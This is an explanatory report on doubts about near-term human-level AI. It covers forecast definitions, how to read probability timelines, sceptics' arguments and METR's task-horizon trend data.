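# Scepticism about near-term human-level AI: why people doubt it and whether the doubts hold up

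## What is being doubted

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, from drafting contracts to designing experiments. Many researchers and companies call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could arrive soon after human-level AI or years later. On Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters, the middle estimate in 2026 was 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years.

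In forecasting, a timeline is a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level. Timeline scepticism is doubt that human-level AI will arrive within the next few years. Many sceptics also treat this doubt as a reason to set aside what such machines might do to employment, security or human control over events. That conclusion needs more than a belief about dates, because the everyday objection "it is far off" combines several claims.

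### Three claims in one objection

Spelled out, the objection usually amounts to this:

1. Human-level AI is remote.
2. Its consequences can therefore wait.
3. They therefore deserve no serious thought now.

A person can believe that human-level AI is far off and still think that preparation should start now. When to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the AI arrives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this with an imaginary email from aliens, who announce that they will reach Earth in fifty years and that humanity should get ready. Few governments would treat the fifty years as a reason to delay. The story comes up in *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant there has medium to long timelines and a fairly low estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but still considers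 AI risk among the most important things to work on.

Some harms may also come before human-level AI does, so the arrival date of AGI is a poor guide to when they will begin. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that systems well short of general intelligence could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

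Someone can also consistently think that action can wait and that the subject deserves serious thought. Sarma and colleagues argue that different policies tolerate different delays. Labour and education policy can follow economic effects as they appear, whereas safety and security measures have to keep up with what the systems can do. Someone who postpones a retraining programme on these grounds has already thought about the subject, and still has to decide what would end the delay. The RAND review suggests triggers such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

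Uncertainty gives people who doubt that superintelligence is imminent another reason to be concerned about it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, broadly sides with the sceptics but finds none of their arguments decisive. Sceptics must therefore accept that they may be wrong, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

A person could also expect human-level AI in 2028 and still refuse to think about it, because they believe nobody outside the laboratories can affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note more generally that two people who accept identical forecasts may choose differently because their aims, options and tolerance for risk differ. Evidence about AI progress can test the claim that human-level AI is far off, but whether its consequences can wait or be ignored also depends on the stakes and on how long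 a useful response would take.

### What counts as arrival

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Other well-informed people at the time still thought AGI was years or decades away. The disagreement is partly about what the machines can do and partly about what should count as AGI.

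**Passing tests.** A list of tests is the simplest milestone to check. The forecasting website Metaculus asks when a "weakly general" system will appear, meaning a single system that can pass a Turing test (a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person), answer school-leaving mathematics questions, resolve ambiguous sentences that call for common sense, and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A more demanding question includes a harder Turing test, programming problems and the assembly of a model car from instructions. In 2026 the median estimate was September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger one, so the choice of tests alone changed the date by about three years.

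People disagree about whether such tests measure generality. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a critic objects that a developer could train one network on the listed tasks without making it good at anything else. The original poster replies that the rules require a single unified system, which would have to be general enough to do many other things. The critic answers that "unified" rules out a patchwork of separate programs but not training for the test, and the critic seems to be right, judging by the wording quoted there. The organisation ARC Prize similarly warns against treating mastery of its own ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, as proof of AGI. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between steps.

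**Automating AI research.** Other forecasters watch for the point at which AI can take over the work of improving AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as AI at roughly the level where a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

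A system could reach either milestone and still be a poor lawyer or teacher. Forecasters care about these milestones because progress could speed up sharply if AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and how strong it would be is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

**Automating all work.** The broadest milestones concern jobs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) has one of the more exact definitions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is close to human-level AI as used here,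 although the standard is well above the typical worker. Full automation of labour is a higher standard still because it includes physical jobs, and forecasts for it are later. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, though differences in wording account for some of the gap.

Even when forecasters agree on the milestone, they may be predicting its first appearance in a laboratory, its spread into ordinary use, or its visible effect on society. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and they could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, although software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100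 million users within two months. Definitions also matter in practice, as participants in wargames held in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### How to read a probability forecast

A careful timeline assigns probabilities to many dates, and a single year only summarises it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains the two most common summaries. The median arrival date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having been reached. The modal year is the year in which the forecaster thinks the milestone is most likely to be reached.

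These can be far apart, because human-level AI cannot arrive earlier than now but can be delayed indefinitely, so most timelines have a long right tail. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a hypothetical forecaster divides her probability for human-level AI as follows.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 15% | 15% |
| 2030–2039 | 35% | 50% |
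| 2040–2059 | 25% | 75% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | 90% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 10% | |

A forecaster who puts half of her probability before the start of 2040 has a median of 2040, and a newspaper might list her among those who think human-level AI is well over a decade away. She also gives it a 15% chance of arriving before 2030. That averages 5% a year for the next three years, compared with 3.5% a year in the 2030s and 1.25% a year in the 2040s and 2050s. If she splits the 15% into 4%, 5% and 6%, and lets the yearly figure fall steadily from 5% in 2030 to 2% in 2039, her single most likely year is 2029. "There is an even chance that it arrives before 2040" and "2029 is the most likely year" are then both accurate reports of what she believes. She has no average date, because she gives some probability to "never", which can't be averaged with dates.

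Her median will also move without any news. If 2030 begins and human-level AI has not arrived, the first row of the table drops out and 85% of the original probability remains, half of which is 42.5%. The 2030s account for 35 points, and the remaining 7.5 take six more years at 1.25 points a year, so her new median is 2046. The median of any forecast with a long tail will move back somewhat in this way, so a receding date doesn't by itself show that the forecaster was wrong, though critics often take it as a sign of that.

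*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was widely misread because readers missed this distinction. It describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project and publication, while 2027 remained his modal prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that basically all the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it. The title named a likely year without implying that the team thought arrival by the end of that year was more likely than not.

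Conditional forecasts need similar care. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It also asked for the date on the assumption that this happens, and here the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The year 2050 is therefore the even-odds date only if AGI comes this century. Without that assumption the figures shrink by a fifth, to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, and the even-odds date slips to the later 2050s. (The sum is approximate, because the middle expert on one question need not be the middle expert on the other.)

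For such reasons, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends publishing two points instead of the median alone, for example that surveyed experts gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The post that opened the Effective Altruism Forum discussion goes further, arguing that, given the stakes, the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving should be the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. That proposal is more about caution than forecasting. The early dates help in judging how soon a precaution might come too late, but the median is a better guide to what will probably happen.

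### The remote, gradual and near-term views

The **remote view** is that human-level AI is decades away or may never come. One participant in the forum discussion puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000 and complains that people who expect it soon neglect experts who stress fundamental research over building larger models.

People who hold the **gradual view** accept that AI is progressing but expect general ability and social change to come slowly and unevenly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously but still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

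The **near-term view** is that human-level AI is likely to arrive within a few years, or has a large chance of doing so. Many who hold this view expect AI research to be automated first and the remaining human advantages to disappear quickly afterwards.

As of December 2026, leading forecasters' medians differ by decades, but the chances they give to the next few years differ much less. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May gave 2050, and its superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, gave 2047, in both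 cases on the condition that AGI comes this century. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, falls between these groups, and his forecast resembles the invented one above. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for full automation as 2040, yet he sees a 10–20% chance of a runaway software-driven advance to superintelligence within three years. Kokotajlo, Patel's other guest, puts that chance above 50%. Patel reports that the two agreed that either figure is high enough to require a plan.

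## The case that human-level AI is far off

### A record of failed dates

The founders of AI research expected to create human-level AI within their careers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first theorem-proving programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, twenty-nine years after Simon and Newell's deadline, and Simon's and Minsky's broader predictions failed altogether.

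These disappointments cost the field much of its funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had had the major impact its researchers had promised. Programs that coped with toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively with the size of the problem. British funding shrank to a few universities, and the Pentagon's research agency also cut its funding at about the same time. Money returned in the early 1980s for "expert systems", which applied rules that programmers had gathered from human specialists. Funding fell again at the end of the decade, when companies found the systems brittle and expensive to maintain.

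Researchers call these slumps AI winters. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) blames them on over-promising and adds that researchers afterwards learned to avoid speculating about the future.

Sceptics infer from past failed forecasts that today's confident dates for human-level AI will be wrong too. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, updates the record of failures with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would make radiologists redundant by 2021, the driverless cars that executives promised long ago, and the March 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by September of that year at the latest.

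The usual reply is that a missed date is evidence about the forecaster but little evidence about how far off the goal is. Attempts at any invention fail until one works. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. The size of a miss also matters. Amodei was wrong about the date, but anyone who thought his prediction was decades premature was further off. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic itself by May 2026.

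Suppose someone knows only that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and have not succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities from so little information, puts the chance of success within the next *k* years at *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1) after *n* years of failure. With *n* at 70, the chance is about 4% for the next three years and 12% for the next ten, and it reaches 50% only in 2097. The record alone therefore supports a median date far in the future, but not near-certainty that human-level AI won't arrive soon. The formula also treats 2027 as no more promising than 1957, although researchers now have vastly more computing power and money.

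If the induction is sound, the predicted date should keep receding while little else changes. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes a test of this. The post compares talk about AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops, and suggests that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025. The post admits that "feels" is open to interpretation. Inside the laboratories, at least, the situation has already changed. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that AI completed at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

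### Abilities that today's systems lack

A better argument that human-level AI is far off starts from how current systems learn. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks this approach will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta after twelve years to build an alternative, for which he has reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

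LeCun set out his position in Seoul in October 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepts that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but most events in the physical world are much harder to predict. Nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can, yet any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. LeCun's alternative is the "world model", a system that learns physical laws and causal relations and can predict the results of its own actions. By the end of November, he was arguing that training on written data alone would never produce human-level intelligence, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports.

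Part of the case compares the amount of data that children and language models learn from. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carry some two megabytes a second to the brain. The total is roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because children born blind grow up intelligent without any of this visual data, although they do learn by acting on the world, which a model trained on text cannot do. A teenager taking a first driving lesson has also already spent sixteen years learning how objects move.

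LeCun's claim is also about a method and doesn't imply a date. Developers already train leading models on images as well as text, and train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. LeCun could be right about the limits of text, and human-level AI could still arrive soon by another route, perhaps through world models like his own.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the speed of learning. Its original title was "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", because a model's internal settings stop changing when training ends, so its skills stay fixed while the world changes. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A human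 professional who had played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players also suspect that their peers then worked out AlphaStar's habits and learned to beat it, while AlphaStar could not adapt to them.

The essay argues that neither more data nor more computing power, the usual answers to slow learning, can close the gap. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. For many skills, the data do not exist. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for example, and negotiators work in private. Even perfect records of the past would not prepare a system for a situation that has changed. The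 essay concludes that AGI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032.

Several of these steps are weaker than they look. AlphaStar had to learn its game without any general knowledge, whereas a trained LLM can often pick up a new task from instructions and a few examples. A developer also has to go through the inefficient training only once, and can then run as many copies of the model as its computers allow, while every human expert has to start learning from childhood. Ord's figure assumes that developers keep using the same method at the same efficiency.

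The essay also treats fast learning as part of the definition of general intelligence, and Bouchard likewise requires an AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does. Human-level AI, as this report uses the term, only has to be able to do nearly every cognitive job, even if it learns inefficiently. Such a system would have much the same effects on the world as one that learned quickly.

The argument holds up best for learning on the job, since most occupations change constantly and many leave few records. Even there, a 2026 result suggests that part of the problem is memory. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles depended on a set-up that preserved its reasoning between steps. The model adapted to new puzzles without any change to its internal settings. But the puzzles are short, so the result doesn't show whether notes and stored reasoning could replace what an employee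 learns over several years.

Sceptics made many of these claims in a form that later events could check. By late 2026 the results were mixed.

| What sceptics said AI could not do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Produce a correct new idea in any academic field | Passed: AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics |
| Carry out long tasks on a computer, with little prospect of rapid improvement | Passed in AI research, where systems complete tasks that take experts hours to days, according to Chan and colleagues |
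| Play a game it has never seen | Largely passed for short puzzle games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 |
| Learn from video as well as LLMs learn from text | Open: LeCun's company is betting that this needs a different kind of system |
| Learn a changing job from little experience | Not shown beyond short tasks |
| Drive anywhere a person can | Not achieved |

The limits that AI has overcome were mostly in digital work where a system can check its answers quickly. Those that remain involve the physical world, scarce data or long experience. This is roughly what one would expect from LeCun's account. But it counts somewhat against the essay on frozen skills, which cited the lack of even one correct new idea as evidence that something fundamental was broken.

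#### What the 76% were asked

The best-known evidence of expert doubt is a survey that the AAAI ran for its 2025 report. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and a fifth were students. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists abilities that researchers found lacking, including long-term planning, continual learning and a basic understanding of the real world.

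The AAAI asked whether scaling would be enough to reach AGI, not when AGI would arrive or how soon researchers might find whatever scaling leaves out. A respondent who expected AGI in 2030 by way of one new idea should have answered "unlikely", as should one who expected it in 2130. According to the same report, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building machines that act in the physical world at human level or beyond. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, told *New Scientist* that the vast investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him. Russell also wrote the story about the aliens' email, so his doubts about scaling have not led him to conclude that preparation can wait.

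The 76% may also describe fewer people than the headlines suggest, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on physically embodied AI, a group the AAAI warns was self-selected. If the share who answered the AGI questions fell between those figures, about 150 to 260 people answered them.

Surveys that do ask about dates find less agreement. Imagining the Digital Future's *thoughts on artificial general intelligence* describes a 2023 canvass in which 231 experts and analysts judged whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of these, 49% thought it unlikely and 45% thought it likely. Some of the 49% may still have expected AGI before 2040, since consensus could lag well behind the technology.

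#### How long a new method would take

If scaling is not enough, the date depends on how quickly a new method can go from first idea to working system. Bouchard thinks it extremely unlikely that this could happen within seven years, even if someone found the idea tomorrow. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that people in 2018 would have said the same about progress that then took place. Within seven years, an approach known in 2018 from a paper or two attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and produced systems that pass doctoral exams and solve new olympiad problems.

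Bouchard answered that the example works against the near-term view. If LLMs are the path to AGI, seven years have not been enough. If they are not, their rapid progress shows only that a lot can happen in seven years, which may still fall short of AGI. Another commenter added that much of today's software and hardware suits the current method and might not carry over to the next. Bouchard is right that nobody has yet gone from first paper to AGI in seven years. But Byrnes was arguing for wider margins of error, and his argument on that point is stronger. The history of one fast-moving method is a poor basis for predicting that the next will reach AGI in seven years, and an equally poor basis for putting the chance of that below one in a thousand.

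If the missing-abilities argument is right, AI systems should keep improving at tasks with plentiful data and quick feedback but remain poor at jobs that lack both. The argument would be seriously weakened if an AI system joined an unfamiliar workplace, learned its habits over several months from ordinary experience, and then did the job as well as an experienced employee. If no system can do that by the early 2030s despite much larger investment, the sceptics will have been right on an important point.

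### A vague term and the people who profit from it

Some critics reject the question of when AGI will arrive. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), by a sociologist and a linguist, calls the term "a vague signifier" whose definitions suit whoever offers them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft was much more exact, setting the threshold at $100 billion in profit.

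Hanna and Bender are mainly concerned with what belief in AGI allows people to do. That belief makes a program that predicts words well seem capable of curing disease or running public services. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, has argued that AI's emissions matter little because AGI will solve climate change. Promises of AGI also helped motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. Hanna and Bender advise readers who hear about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

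Others extend the charge to warnings of catastrophe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products look more powerful, as Wennerberg (2026) recounts in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

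Jensen Huang, who announced the arrival of AGI without defining it, has a commercial interest in the claim because he heads the company that sells most of the chips for it. Such an announcement deserves little weight, but that is no reason to believe that AGI is far off. If "AGI" has no definite meaning, a forecast that it is decades away is as empty as a forecast that it is two years away. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down a test first, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its definition based on the performance of professionals.

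Sceptics also disagree about whether talk of doom helps the companies. LeCun calls it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in an interview for Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The AAAI report also questions whether a company benefits from a story in which its product ends humanity. Wennerberg, who takes no position on the predictions, presumes that the safety researchers who make them are sincere. Forlini's article provides some evidence for this. It mentions reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear that their work could cause serious harm. That would be an unusual reaction to their own employer's advertising, although their sincerity doesn't show that the predictions are right.

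Sceptics can have a financial interest in their position too. LeCun's company needs investors who believe that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. If we ignored everyone with a stake in the question, we would hear from almost no one who has built these systems.

If talk of AGI is mainly salesmanship, insiders should privately expect much less than their companies announce, and the products should keep failing tests that the sellers did not write. A system that independent testers found to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, as originally worded, would refute that explanation. It would not answer Hanna and Bender's political complaint, because a technology can work as advertised and still be used as an excuse to neglect public services.

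### The argument that nobody has a roadmap

The fullest recent statement of the remote view comes from six philosophers and computer scientists. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, call the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless" and regard the energy that companies burn in pursuit of it as the greater danger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

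1. The companies' confidence rests largely on the idea that AI systems will take over AI research and so improve themselves.
2. Nobody can say exactly what this would require. Obstacles could appear in hardware, data or training methods, or in cognitive science, where necessary discoveries may still be missing.
3. Nobody knows how to build AGI, because anyone who knew would have done it already.
4. If people can't yet build machines more intelligent than themselves, there is no reason to think that the machines they build will manage it.
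5. The claim that AGI will come soon is therefore pure speculation, and any rational estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity should be vanishingly small.

Automated research is central to many near-term forecasts. Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation of AI research within the next few years "should be taken seriously". Hattiangadi and colleagues, who take their version of the forecast from this paper, describe it more strongly, as predicting that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Showing that full automation by 2028 is doubtful therefore does not contradict the paper.

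The point about obstacles is sound, and Chan and colleagues largely concede it. They discuss several possible bottlenecks, including diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, and call the evidence mixed. Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude at this stage that the near-term claim is "highly uncertain", which seems right.

It is less clear that anyone who knew how to build AGI would already have built it. Engineers who know how to build a power station still need years to build one. More importantly, inventors often succeed without a roadmap. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained the theory of such engines. The lack of a roadmap makes it hard to predict when AGI will arrive, but it could come early as well as late.

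The programmers of the best chess computers could not have beaten a world champion themselves. They only needed to know how to write a program that would search for winning moves. Although chess is a narrower field, this counts against the claim that people can't build machines that outdo them in designing AI. Some AI research works in a similar way, because a system can try a change to a training method, measure the result and keep what helps. The comparison fails where results are slow or hard to measure, which may be true of choosing a worthwhile research question.

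Hattiangadi and colleagues also say there is no evidence that AI systems are even remotely likely to work out AGI on their own. They are right that writing and debugging code is not enough. But Chan and colleagues cite cases beyond coding in which AI systems have independently found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and in some settings have predicted more accurately which research ideas will succeed. GPT-6, however, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. So there is some evidence, but it is thin and mixed.

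The largest gap in the argument is the final step from "highly uncertain" to "vanishingly small". Someone who does not know what remains to be discovered can't be almost sure that discovering it will take a long time. Hattiangadi and colleagues would need a positive reason to think that the missing pieces are numerous or slow to find, but they say only that they might be. Their conclusion also doesn't specify a time period. Even if AGI were certain not to come before 2060, we still wouldn't know how dangerous it would be when it came.

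Hattiangadi and colleagues don't say what would change their minds, but their reasoning implies that AI systems should keep speeding up routine research while people continue to supply the new ideas. If a system devised a major advance in training without human direction, and its successors went on to do the same, that would remove their central doubt. The mid-2028 extrapolation can be checked sooner and more easily. If months-long research projects still need people at every important step by then, that will be evidence for their view, though it won't show that AGI is decades away.

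## The case that human-level AI may be only years away

People who expect human-level AI soon argue from trends and rarely claim to know exactly how to build it. AI systems already do a large part of the work of AI research, their share is growing quickly, and better systems help produce still better ones. If this continues, the weaknesses that sceptics point to, such as poor learning on the job, become research problems for AI systems that work faster than people and that a company can copy at will.

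In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. His co-founder Demis Hassabis, whose estimate of two to three years Kanchwala reported in October, is predicting something harder, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test Hassabis proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Both men have an interest in their company's success and presumably see much of the same evidence, so their agreement on short timelines adds little to that evidence.

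### How METR measures progress

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.
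2. The AI system attempts each task six times, with much the same instructions and tools. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the system's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the system's horizon, and *b* determines how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, a system with a 40-hour horizon has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of ten hours or less, so the useful horizon is considerably shorter for jobs that demand reliability.

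A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the system usually finishes them much faster. It doesn't mean that the system can do anything a person can do in two hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR bases the two hours on a new employee or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. Debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault counts as one long task, but a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

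The horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the best systems' horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days if the calculation starts with models from 2023, and 89 days if it starts with models from 2024. These later figures are less certain. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so changing the tasks alone moved it by 20 days. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the others.

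These weaknesses affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

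Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so this easier range may explain part of the faster trend since 2023, but it can't explain the most recent growth. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours in January 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

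METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. When a system succeeds at almost everything, there are too few failures to show at what task length its chance of success drops to 50%. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

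### Where the trend leads

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was new. It would take about two doublings to reach a work month of 167 hours, and between five and six to reach a work year of 2,000 hours. The table shows when a system would have an even chance of completing tasks of these lengths, at the recent rate of growth and at the slower rate since 2019.

| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
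|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 2.1 | 7 months (spring 2027) | 14 months (late 2027) |
| One work year | 5.6 | 20 months (spring 2028) | 40 months (around the start of 2030) |

The forecast dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting point, especially for the longer tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is shorter by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, every date slips by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

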